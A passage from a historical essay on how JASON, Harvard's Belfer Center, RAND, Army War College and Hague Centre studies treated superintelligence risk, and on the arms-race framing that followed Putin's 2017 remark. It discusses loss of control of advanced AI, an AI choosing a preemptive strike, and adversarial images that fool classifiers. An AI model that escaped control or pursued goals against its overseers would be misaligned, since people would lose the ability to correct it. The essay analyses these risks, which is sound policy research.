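The argument is reasonably sound as advice about what safety researchers should have studied in 2016, but much weaker on how fast the government should advance AI and what it should demand of developers. The council may have partly recognized this. It added that worries about superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI", a warning that would be pointless if those worries led to the same policies.

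### What the Pentagon asked JASON

The Pentagon's research office, which was interested in building general AI, requested JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Military robots performed badly in open and unpredictable surroundings, and the office thought it needed a science of general machine intelligence to improve them. JASON advised against spending much on this. It found that AGI research was not advancing rapidly and that using narrow AI to assist people was much more promising.

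The study is best known for JASON's remark, made after quoting Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, that the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. These claims rested on predictions about AGI, which JASON described as "one small area of research within AI". It saw no sign in that area of a revolution like the one in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. For support, it quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers convened by Stanford University, who had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

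The word "imminent" matters because the panel was considering the years up to 2030, and Bostrom had not predicted a catastrophe by then. Someone who worried about 2050 could accept everything the panel said. So although JASON's reason for calling the fears uninformed reads like a rebuttal, it was an argument for postponing the question.

JASON also cited no survey of computer scientists. It was probably right that most were doubtful, since the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligence. But a researcher can think superintelligence unlikely and still think the concern well informed. One of the experts who briefed JASON, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was openly concerned. Two months before the study appeared,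 Dafoe and Russell (2016) had answered Oren Etzioni's claims about expert opinion in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni replied that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data. That is a good standard, and JASON's remark does not meet it. Even the Pentagon, in its instructions for the study, mentioned that "many leading AI researchers" had expressed concern.

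### Automatic and autonomous

JASON thought that the Pentagon had added to the public's fears by using the word "autonomy". The word can mean freedom of will or action, as people have, or the ability to follow a set of rules, perhaps a complicated one, in response to sensors. JASON preferred to call the second ability "automatic". Its examples included a jet that could land itself on an aircraft carrier, a DARPA ship that tracked submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot that asked for a password and could shoot anyone who gave the wrong one. JASON wrote that such weapons were "in no sense a step" towards a machine that sets its own goals.

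This was a useful correction for readers who confused drones with the Terminator. It does less to answer Bostrom, whose hypothetical paperclip maker gets its goal from its designers and becomes dangerous because of the methods it finds to achieve that goal.

A sharp division between rule-following machines and free agents leaves out the kind of system that most worried safety researchers, and such systems already existed. JASON explained reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise a score chosen by its programmers. Google DeepMind's Atari player had learned 43 games this way and played about half of them better than people. Its programmers had set its goal but had not written its strategy. The cleaning robot that blinds itself would be the same kind of system.

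The study's line between narrow and general AI was not very firm either. JASON remarked that successes in AI kept moving it. In 1997 The New York Times had said that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo won such a match in 2016, but JASON saw it as a combination of neural networks, search and reinforcement learning, not a breakthrough in general machine cognition.

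JASON also discussed a photograph of a street accordionist. No AI system at the time could tell whether a passer-by was going to put money in the musician's bag, but JASON thought that deep learning systems with enough data on human behaviour might one day discuss the question plausibly. If so, general AI could come from deep learning, the fastest-moving part of the field, as systems gained one ability after another. The lack of progress in the small specialism called AGI would then be no guide to when general AI might arrive.

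### A panda that becomes a gibbon

The most worrying part of the study is its account of neural networks. JASON judged deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities", qualities such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. It suspected that deep learning's newness was only part of the reason. Training automatically sets the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in a large network. Two networks trained for the same job on different data, or on the same data in a different order, end up with different numbers and may give different answers in rare cases. Nobody can tell how a network works by reading its numbers, so its response to all possible inputs is "unknowable".

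In one of the study's examples, a network labels a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers calculate how small changes to the pixels would move the answer towards "gibbon", then add a pattern of such changes multiplied by 0.007. The result still looks like the same panda to a person, but the network labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

The arithmetic of a single artificial neuron helps to explain this. The neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If someone shifts every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the total, the total changes by

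$$\Delta z = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, n\, \bar{w}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million input values. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the total moves by $21{,}000\,\bar{w}$, although no single value has contributed more than a speck. Real networks are more complicated, but over small changes many of them behave in much this way.

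JASON thought such mistakes might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons. It also thought testing could not be relied on to find them all. Andrew Moore, a computer science dean at Carnegie Mellon University, had told a White House workshop that the most effective safeguard was to list every type of bad outcome and test for each, but JASON concluded from commercial experience that it is very hard to think of them all in advance. JASON suggested making neural networks one part of a larger system, supervised by more conventional software.

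Misreading a panda is a failure of perception and does not suggest that a machine is about to take over the world, but the same ignorance would matter more in a more capable machine. Bostrom had doubted that tests could prove an advanced system safe, and JASON had given a separate, technical reason to doubt that tests could do so for neural networks in general.

In its last question to JASON, the Pentagon mentioned the researchers' open letter on AI and asked whether anyone could verify that AI systems would "do what we want them to do". JASON replied in an appendix that verification was "at present, immature", and recommended that the Pentagon help to turn AI into a proper engineering discipline.

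### The science-fiction label

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation that works on nuclear weapons and other security issues, publicised the study in January 2017. Its summary was accurate about deep learning's unreliability, but it went further than JASON in adding that a revolt of robots against their creators "may be permanently in the realm of fiction". Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, went further still. Steven Aftergood of the federation told Motherboard that JASON's reports did not set policy but were often influential, and that they gave Pentagon officials a "reality check".

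Science fiction was already a common theme in official discussion. The White House council noted that loss of control to superintelligent machines had "long been the subject of science fiction stories". JASON wrote that AGI was prominent among "futurists, science fiction writers, and the public". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, was blunter, writing in the center's comments to the White House that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

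Whether an idea has appeared in science fiction has little to do with whether it is true. H. G. Wells, for example, put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Calling the risk science fiction also tends to replace Bostrom's argument with a film plot, and refuting the plot does not refute the argument. The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea of machines becoming sentient. MIRI explained in its submission that the concern was about systems that pursue their programmed goals "all too well" and had little to do with Hollywood's rebellious machines.

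Some people who used the label had a sensible purpose. A group representing AI researchers in the Association for Computing Machinery complained that the press relied on science-fiction scenarios and celebrity opinions. It warned that people who overestimate AI may use it carelessly and come to harm, a real danger that JASON's panda illustrates. Hagemann argued that officials should not speak in alarming terms without a "quantifiable risk". But that test would be unusually strict if applied only to AI, since security analysts plan for nuclear war and surprise attack without agreed probabilities.

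Manuel Beltran of Boeing, one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, also took general AI seriously. He told the White House that narrow AI had obvious benefits and should go ahead unimpeded, but that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, reminded officials that I. J. Good had recognized decades earlier that such concerns might sound fanciful. Good had tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth to the economy. He arrived at a million times the value of John Maynard Keynes, but could not tell whether the figure should be positive or negative. He wrote that the question was "worthy of emphasis outside science fiction".

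## 2017 and 2018: studies that named superintelligence as a possible threat

In July 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, that superintelligence might threaten human existence. Six months earlier, JASON had reported that most computer scientists thought such fears uninformed. Allen and Chan wrote the study for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services. Matheny was an unusual sponsor because he had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

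### Lessons from four older technologies

Allen and Chan expected AI to change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They studied how the US government had dealt with each of these and drew five lessons:

1. Radical technology leads governments to consider radical policies. With AI, these might be as extreme as the ideas of the first nuclear decades.
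2. Some arms races are unavoidable, but governments can manage them.
3. Governments must both promote and restrain business. After the Second World War, Britain sold Rolls-Royce's Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union, and Soviet engineers copied it for a fighter that killed Western pilots in Korea.
4. Safety improves when a government gives the job to a formal organisation with money, skilled staff and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights.
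5. As a technology changes, so does the national interest. When biological weapons became cheaper and simpler to make, the United States stopped developing them.

This method is better for predicting what governments will do than what machines will do. Allen and Chan chose four technologies that had all transformed warfare, so the comparison can't show whether AI will. Aircraft and warheads also don't pursue goals of their own. Germs come closest, since they spread without orders, but they don't plan. Any argument that superintelligence might escape human control therefore had to come from another source, which in practice was Bostrom.

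The second lesson also relies on a weak example, an international treaty of 1899 that banned attacks from the air but failed to prevent the air war of 1914–18. Allen and Chan concluded that preventing wider military use of AI was probably impossible. But the 1899 ban ran for only five years, and France and Germany stayed out when governments renewed it in 1907, so its failure is weak evidence that stronger treaties would fail. The biological-weapons case may be a better guide for superintelligence. The United States gave up those weapons partly because it expected to be worse off in a world where many others had them, and a machine that might turn on its own builders would give every government a similar reason for restraint.

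### "Speculative but plausible"

Allen and Chan assumed that general AI was decades away, and most of their examples involved nearer-term technology, such as software that analyses satellite images or forges video. But they also wrote that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggested that general AI, and especially superintelligence, posed "a potentially existential threat to humanity". The Washington Times (2017) quoted the sentence in full.

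The sentence is heavily hedged and has no probability attached. The White House council had seen little reason to let the same concern affect current policy. Allen and Chan instead connected it to their first lesson, suggesting that governments might consider radical policies if they came to share Bostrom's view of superintelligence. This forecast could come true even if Bostrom was wrong, so an intelligence agency that dismissed superintelligence would still want to know whether Beijing or Moscow believed in it.

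Their policy advice had three goals: preserving the US lead in technology, supporting peaceful use, and managing catastrophic risk. Four of their eleven recommendations came under the last of these:

- The National Security Council and the State Department should study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty.
- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should set up organisations dedicated to AI safety.
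- DARPA should fund research on fail-safe AI systems.
- The National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, NIST, should look for technical answers to AI forgery.

An official could have adopted all four recommendations without believing in superintelligence. The proposal for safety organisations was the most relevant to Bostrom's problem, because Allen and Chan also wanted the government to consider bodies that would work on safety across all government and commercial AI. Such a body could have started with misfiring drones and moved on to more capable systems as they appeared. Allen and Chan also recommended that the Pentagon fund long-term strategic studies of AI, which could have covered general AI.

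The Washington Times article on the study opened with the possible destruction of humanity but was mostly about robot assassins, driverless car bombs and swarms of drones. Specialists seem to have valued the study for similar nearer-term material. In a reading list on AI and international security, the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot (2018) put Allen and Chan first in a section on "short- to medium-term" effects.

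### RAND's workshops on nuclear war

Edward Geist, who had called superintelligence a practical impossibility in 2015, was working at RAND by 2018. That year, he and Andrew Lohn, a RAND engineer, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* The paper drew on three RAND workshops in May and June 2017, where participants looked ahead to 2040.

Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica. The 19 who met in San Francisco included prominent AI researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, as well as nuclear-weapon experts from the national laboratories. The 15 who met in Arlington, Virginia, included people from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Geist and Lohn did not name any participants, but noted that they were probably more interested in AI safety than was typical in their fields, so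 less worried views may have been underrepresented.

Nuclear specialists sometimes expected more from AI than AI researchers did. In San Francisco, a group of mostly nuclear specialists thought AI could find and track an enemy's missile launchers. A second group, which included a leading expert on AI-generated fakes, thought the enemy could fool any such system.

Geist and Lohn sorted opinion into three camps:

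| Camp | AI and nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Complacents | The problems are too complex, and the data too scarce, for AI to upset the nuclear balance | Unlikely, but probably safer than people |
| Alarmists | AI that barely works could still frighten rivals, and could fail in use | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity on purpose or by accident |
| Subversionists | Enemies could make AI fail, which might help or harm stability | Hard to trick and hard for people to control |

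At least one recognised group, the Alarmists, held that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. The paper's conclusion gives a very different impression. Geist and Lohn wrote there that experts dismissed "the Hollywood nightmare of malevolent AIs trying to destroy humanity with nuclear weapons" and worried about more mundane matters. Strictly, this rejects only a scenario in which AI is malevolent and uses nuclear weapons. The superintelligence the Alarmists described could kill everyone inadvertently and without nuclear weapons. Someone who read only the conclusion would probably take it for a rebuttal of Bostrom.

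An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) brought the contrast with films to a wider public, reassuring readers that Hollywood's killer robots were not the real worry. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, called current AI "a far cry from computers that become self-aware and turn against their creators". That was true in 2018, but the remark did not cover future AI.

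### Why superintelligence seemed irrelevant to nuclear strategy

Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside for two reasons. They noted that most AI experts did not seem to think it imminent or inevitable. They also argued that even if it did arrive, it would have little relevance to nuclear strategy, because a benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war and a hostile one would have many other ways to cause extinction.

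This makes sense for the world after superintelligence appears. It overlooks the years before, and Geist and Lohn's own account of missile launchers suggests why those years could be dangerous. Russia and China rely on missiles that move around by road or rail. Even an AI that knew exactly where a launcher was could not stop it from driving away while a warhead was in flight. If the launcher travels at speed $v$ for time $t$, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius $vt$. If each warhead destroys everything within a radius $r$, then the number of warheads needed to cover that circle is at least

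$$N \geq \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2$$

Halving the flight time therefore cuts this minimum to a quarter. In RAND's more detailed model, an attacker would need three large submarine-launched warheads with a ten-minute flight to cover one launcher, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by. Even with better AI, an attacker would have to move its weapons close to the launchers to carry out a disarming strike.

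Geist had warned in 2015 that drones able to track submarines could push a government to fire first in a crisis. He and Lohn later added that the AI "needs only to be perceived as capable" to have this effect, whether or not it worked.

The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. A government that believed a rival was close to building one might attack to stop it, whether or not the rival could have succeeded. Gubrud had warned of a similar pressure in 1997. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) based a proposed form of deterrence on this pressure, in which states sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI. The paper called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Allen and Chan had expected radical policy ideas of this kind.

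The workshops did come close to the problem of losing control in a different way, when participants discussed an AI that would advise leaders on whether to escalate a war. It would have no connection to the launchers, but people might come to trust it more than their human advisers. Some participants could not imagine leaders accepting this, while others easily could. The difference seemed generational, with younger people more comfortable giving up some control. One Arlington group suggested that an AI could serve as an arms-control regime, monitoring the parties and ruling on violations without human input.

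Geist and Lohn judged that people might trust AI advisers on nuclear war too early. An adviser could have learned from false data, or an enemy could work out which inputs would mislead it. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) also highlighted the danger of commanders launching strikes on an AI's bad advice. These dangers don't require superintelligence, but a government used to following a machine's advice on nuclear war would be poorly placed to resist a more capable machine with goals of its own.

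### An Army officer's two accounts

Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel studying at the Army War College, was much blunter. On 3 May 2017, Sullivan (2017) published an article in War Room, the college's online magazine, calling for the threat from AI to become a permanent part of national security and military strategy. He rested this on five premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is realistic.
2. People will develop it without effective limits.
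3. It will emerge outside the defence industry, probably from a private company.
4. The interests of its developers will differ from those of the United States.
5. It will threaten humanity's existence.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. But even a far smaller chance of an existential threat would be ample reason for a strategy. Sullivan's best argument was of this sort. He acknowledged that he might be engaging in "ridiculous speculation", but thought that misplaced complacency would be as harmful with superintelligence as it is with epidemics or nuclear deterrence.

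Sullivan's evidence was less impressive. He relied on an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, where the median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5%, higher than the estimate for nuclear war. The respondents were not a neutral sample, because they had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes organised by Bostrom's institute. Sullivan's second premise is the weakest. He held that nobody could control an intelligence explosion because it is unintended "by definition", but I. J. Good's original account included no such condition, and a definition could not settle whether control is possible. He was more convincing about private companies, which had the money and the users to move faster than any government.

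Sullivan only sketched the strategy. He wanted the government to define the security risks, shape and control AI where possible, and have some hedge against a hostile system, but he did not say what the hedge might be.

In sharp contrast, Sullivan's longer paper, *Strategic Robotpower* (2018), dismissed a malevolent-seeming superintelligence as "science fiction" and put serious study of the risk "beyond the scope of this paper". For his analysis, Sullivan assumed that any harm from general AI would be manageable and fall short of an existential threat. An earlier version of the paper had won a research prize for the college's class of 2017, so both texts date from the same period of study.

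Sullivan may have changed his mind, but the structure of the longer paper is a simpler explanation. He organised it around the four themes of the 2015 National Security Strategy: defence of the country and its allies, international order, values and prosperity. Autonomous weapons and the growing power of Google fit those headings easily. Anyone who read only the paper and not the magazine article would reasonably conclude that he dismissed the risk. He also wasn't the first to raise it in the military press. In a footnote he cited an April 2015 article in Joint Force Quarterly by Randy Eshelman and Douglas Derrick on the security threat from artificial agents.

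### The view from The Hague

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017) included superintelligence in a framework for defence planning. De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs wrote it for a European think tank, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, in a programme that the Dutch defence ministry helped to fund. Their grid had narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence along the top, and the armed forces, the defence ministry, the wider government, and a "defense and security ecosystem" that also included companies and citizens down the side. They observed that most writing on military AI dealt only with the first corner of this grid, where narrow AI helps today's forces do their existing jobs.

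De Spiegeleire and his co-authors reported that most experts expected general AI by mid-century, with superintelligence following fairly quickly. The White House council had used a broadly similar forecast as a reason to wait, but they pointed out that mid-century was "within the time horizon of current long-term defense planning". Armed forces keep ships and aircraft for decades, so a country ordering them in 2017 was already choosing equipment for the 2040s.

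They agreed with what they took to be the majority of analysts, who anticipated "major – maybe even existential – threats" from superintelligence. Drawing on evolution, they argued that humans had overcome stronger animals and outlasted the Neanderthals because humans were good at cooperating and sharing knowledge, and that a more intelligent rival might overcome humans in turn. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, however, which complicates the analogy. If cooperation was the deciding factor, many moderately intelligent machines that could share everything they learned might be more dangerous than a single brilliant one.

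Their practical advice was less detailed towards the superintelligence end of the grid, where they called for a dialogue with everyone concerned and a "fundamental rethink of defense". The last of their seven recommendations was for defence organisations to start thinking about superintelligence and to talk to the people already working on it. In an unusual diplomatic proposal, they imagined governments cooperating on control of AI "behind the flag of homo sapiens" while still building up their own AI forces. They thought small and medium-sized countries might be well placed to start this cooperation, and saw it as a possible subject for talks with China and Russia, which American writers at the time mostly treated as rivals in AI.

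### Shared influences

These writers had more freedom than most defence analysts to ask about the distant future. Matheny already cared about extinction. RAND's workshops were part of a project on security in 2040, and RAND paid for them from donations and its own income, so no military office had set the question. Sullivan was a student. The Dutch ministry was a more conventional sponsor, but the Netherlands was a small country that could not match American spending, so it had good reason to look beyond the next generation of weapons.

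Many of them also drew on the same small group of people. Bostrom's institute had employed Matheny and run the survey that Sullivan cited, and Geist and Lohn took their account of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. The Hague study recommended the Asilomar principles, which came from a January 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, the charity that Musk had supported. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if several security organisations had reached the same view independently. The overlap suggests that analysts took the subject more seriously once they had encountered the argument in its original form, though people who were already worried may have sought it out.

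### What became of the proposals

The government adopted parts of Allen and Chan's agenda, generally those that made sense without superintelligence. In 2019 DARPA began a programme to protect machine learning from deceptive inputs, like the altered panda image JASON had described. The Pentagon opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, and Allen later directed strategy and policy there, but the center's main job was to get AI into use. The National Security Agency created an AI Security Center in 2023 to protect AI systems from attack and theft. The government also set up the AI Safety Institute that year, the closest match to the safety organisations Allen and Chan had wanted. It belonged to the Commerce Department, outside the military and the intelligence agencies.

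An idea from the San Francisco workshop had a larger effect on US policy, or at least anticipated it. Several AI researchers there argued that governments might be able to control AI through its hardware because so few factories made advanced chips, though many other participants doubted it. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It was using the same bottleneck to hold back a competitor, not for arms control as the workshop had discussed. Geist and Lohn's own suggestion, that nuclear powers agree to keep certain weapons away from one another's mobile launchers, had less success. The treaty that had banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles of intermediate range collapsed in 2019.

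The Netherlands took a diplomatic lead in February 2023 by hosting the first international summit on responsible military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the resulting call to action. The summit addressed the use of AI by armed forces, not the control of superintelligence.

It took even longer for a major security think tank to host long-term study of general AI. Matheny became president of RAND in 2022. By September 2025, RAND had a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which helped commission the essays by Kreps and colleagues on US-Chinese competition to build general AI.

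## September 2017 onward: Putin's remark and the arms-race frame

On 1 September 2017, a few months after RAND's workshops on nuclear war, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in artificial intelligence "will become the ruler of the world". American analysts quoted the line for years. It fit the arms-race frame, in which the main question is which country leads and the main danger is falling behind. Analysts who used this frame had little reason to ask whether the leading country might lose control of its AI, although a description of a race can include that danger.

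### Putin, Beijing and Musk

Putin was in Yaroslavl for a national "open lesson" on the first day of the school year. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), were mostly advice about choosing a career. But he also called competition between countries "strong and even fierce", and admitted that some of Russia's competitors had larger populations and more advanced technology.

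Putin turned to AI later in the event. *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence...* (Associated Press, 2017) reported that he saw "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now". He thought it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. He also expected that drones would fight future wars and that the side that lost its drones would have to surrender. *Whoever masters artificial intelligence will rule world* (Zee News) quoted him comparing the promised sharing to what Russia already did with nuclear technology.

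Putin's full comment is less threatening than its famous sentence, though it is hardly conciliatory. Russia was well behind the United States and China in AI, so it had an obvious interest in opposing a monopoly. The nuclear technology Russia shares is mainly power stations, so Putin promised less than he seemed to when he compared sharing AI to sharing nuclear technology. He also didn't specify which threats he had in mind, and there is no sign that he meant superintelligence.

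Beijing had provided more substantial evidence of a race that July than Putin's remark to schoolchildren. China's State Council, in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), instructed every ministry and provincial government to help "build China's first-mover advantage" in AI. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, highlighted the goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. They also pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily long before the government set any targets.

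Elon Musk responded to the news about Putin on 4 September by tweeting that, in his opinion, national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk voices concern on AI's potential to cause World War III* (2017) also quotes his reply to a follower that an AI might start the war itself, "if it decides that a preemptive strike is the most probable path to victory".

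Musk's two tweets describe different dangers. In the first, governments fight each other over AI. In the second, a machine with the goal of winning chooses a method its owners may not have wanted, which is close to Bostrom's worry about badly specified goals. Musk gave no evidence for either, and security analysts were better equipped to study the first because they already knew how to analyze wars between governments.

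### A popular way to begin

In May 2018, the political scientist Michael Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* with Putin's remark. A CNAS report that June cited the remark and China's 2030 goal in its introduction as evidence that the United States was "not alone in this technology race". Paul Scharre, a senior researcher at CNAS, used the remark as the first sentence of *Killer Apps* (2019), an article in Foreign Affairs, and added that Putin's view had "become commonplace in global capitals". Both the report and Scharre's article left out Putin's mention of unpredictable threats and his objection to monopoly.

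Analysts who opened with Putin's remark didn't necessarily agree with it. Scharre quoted it in order to argue against thinking of AI as a race. Horowitz considered whether private companies might spread military AI so quickly that the first country to develop it would gain much less than Putin supposed. Still, the repeated use of the quotation suggests that asking who leads had become the normal place to start, even for people who doubted that it was the right question.

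Some of those who promoted the idea of an AI race had a commercial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea, describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which CSIS and the defence contractor Booz Allen compared the contest over AI to the space race. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. He had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, which is a reason to check his claim carefully but doesn't make it false.

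### Why extinction drops out

Analysts using the arms-race frame start by ranking countries. In July 2018, another CNAS report (2018) compared AI with earlier industrial revolutions and noted that the latest, in information technology, had helped the United States pull further ahead of other countries. Ranking works well for steam engines and computers because countries that adopted them early did gain power over those that didn't. It can't account for human extinction, which would leave no country ahead of any other.

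The ranking also assumes that whoever owns the best AI controls it. Putin's remark depends on this, because in it the leading country rules the world through AI. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, similarly warned that a rival might build more powerful AI and "use it to gain an insurmountable military edge". The assumption is mostly safe for narrow AI. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs may make mistakes, but it won't try to take control of the launchers. Bostrom, however, questioned whether the owner of a superintelligence would stay in control of it, and an analyst who assumes so has answered that question without discussing it.

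If AI is an asset, every month of delay in getting it is a loss. The foreword to *A Candle in the Dark*, a strategy paper for the Atlantic Council (Nurkin and Rodriguez 2019), warned that "ceding leadership" in AI at such a critical time would endanger the US-led international order. One benefit of testing a system for another month is a lower chance of losing control of it, but an analyst who assumes the system will stay under control gives that benefit no value. Years later Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, did explicitly weigh both risks, writing in an order quoted in a Lawfare article that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

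If AI is an arms race, caution can look like a concession to the other side, and so can joint research on safety. An April 2018 essay in Defense One said it was unlikely that any major military would "tie its hands" over such an important technology, or that anyone could verify an agreement. CSET's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* supported joint safety research because it might prevent accidents, but acknowledged that it might also make a competitor's military AI more reliable and so help the competitor deploy it sooner.

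That concern makes sense for weapons, since an enemy's missile is more dangerous if it works, but it is backwards for a superintelligence whose failure could kill everyone. In that case, a country should want its rival's system to be as safe as possible, and might even give away its best safety research.

### Kania and military stability

Elsa Kania of CNAS wrote about both the race and safety. In *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution*, published by Lawfare on 19 September, Kania (2017) quoted Putin's line and Musk's tweet about a third world war, but not Musk's follow-up about an AI starting one. She wrote that general AI or superintelligence "merits discussion, but it remains a relatively distant possibility". She then turned to dangers she considered nearer, which came from "the present limitations of AI, rather than its potential power or questions of controllability".

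She chose undramatic examples. The Pentagon's Project Maven was about to use image-recognition software on military video, and the Chinese army was funding similar work. Something could go wrong even if neither military put AI in charge of a weapon. A program might misidentify an object in a satellite photograph or mistranslate an intercepted message, and the error could reach a commander during a crisis. An enemy could also feed the software false data.

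Kania doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons was feasible, but she thought that the United States, China and Russia all still wanted to avoid an accidental war. She therefore proposed measures that each could adopt out of self-interest:

- testing military AI in open, uncontrolled conditions
- having more than one way to check its outputs
- building in "circuit breakers" to stop an unintended escalation
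- making systems able to explain their results, and keeping people in control where feasible

This is a clear case of postponement. Kania didn't argue that superintelligence was impossible or harmless, and she gave no forecast to support the word "distant". She also noted that AI had mastered Go "at least a decade earlier than expected", which is a reason to be less confident about which other achievements are far off. Success at one board game is weak evidence about general AI, but an article that set superintelligence aside as distant should have at least briefly discussed the surprise.

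### A race that everyone can lose

Four years before Putin's remark, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of an AI race in which the winner might cause a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

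A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if $e$ is 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

Suppose two teams have $\mu = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect a payoff of 0.50. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 68%. Its AI would then have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but its expected payoff still rises to $0.68 \times 0.9 \approx 0.61$. The careful team's expected payoff falls to 0.32, so it has good reason to cut its own safety. Once it matches the first team, each can expect only 0.45, which is less than when both took full precautions.

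They don't stop there. Cutting safety by a further tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. Against this, the cut adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$ with $n$ teams. Further cuts stop paying when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

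If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. In the example it is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.125, a quarter of what it would get if both chose full safety. Neither team can raise its payoff by being more careful on its own.

With $\mu$ still at 0.5, the chance of disaster for other levels of enmity and for a larger field is:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
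|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |

More rivalry and more competitors make things worse for everyone, including the winner. More surprisingly, knowing more about the rivals' capabilities can also make things worse. If the two bitter rivals in the example know exactly how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 83%, because the leader knows how many precautions it can take without being overtaken, and in a close race it can take few.

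These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single contest, decided entirely by the first AI, among teams that dislike each other equally, know the odds of a disaster and choose rationally. There is also no way to measure $\mu$ for a real technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later study that builds on the model, notes that it also assumes a disaster is equally bad for all competitors. That assumption fits extinction much better than a drone crash.

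In the model, a team that doesn't believe in the disaster sees no danger in cutting safety, so the $1/n$ on the right of the equation disappears and the team takes no precautions. An analyst who treats AI as an asset that its owner controls makes the same omission, because he counts the gain from winning but not the risk that the winner's AI causes a disaster.

Enmity measures how bad losing would be compared with a disaster. Most governments would presumably prefer a rival's success to human extinction, even if they would hate both. In the example, two teams with an enmity of 0.25 are perfectly careful. So two governments that took extinction seriously might well restrain themselves, but talk of a rival becoming "ruler of the world" would raise their enmity again.

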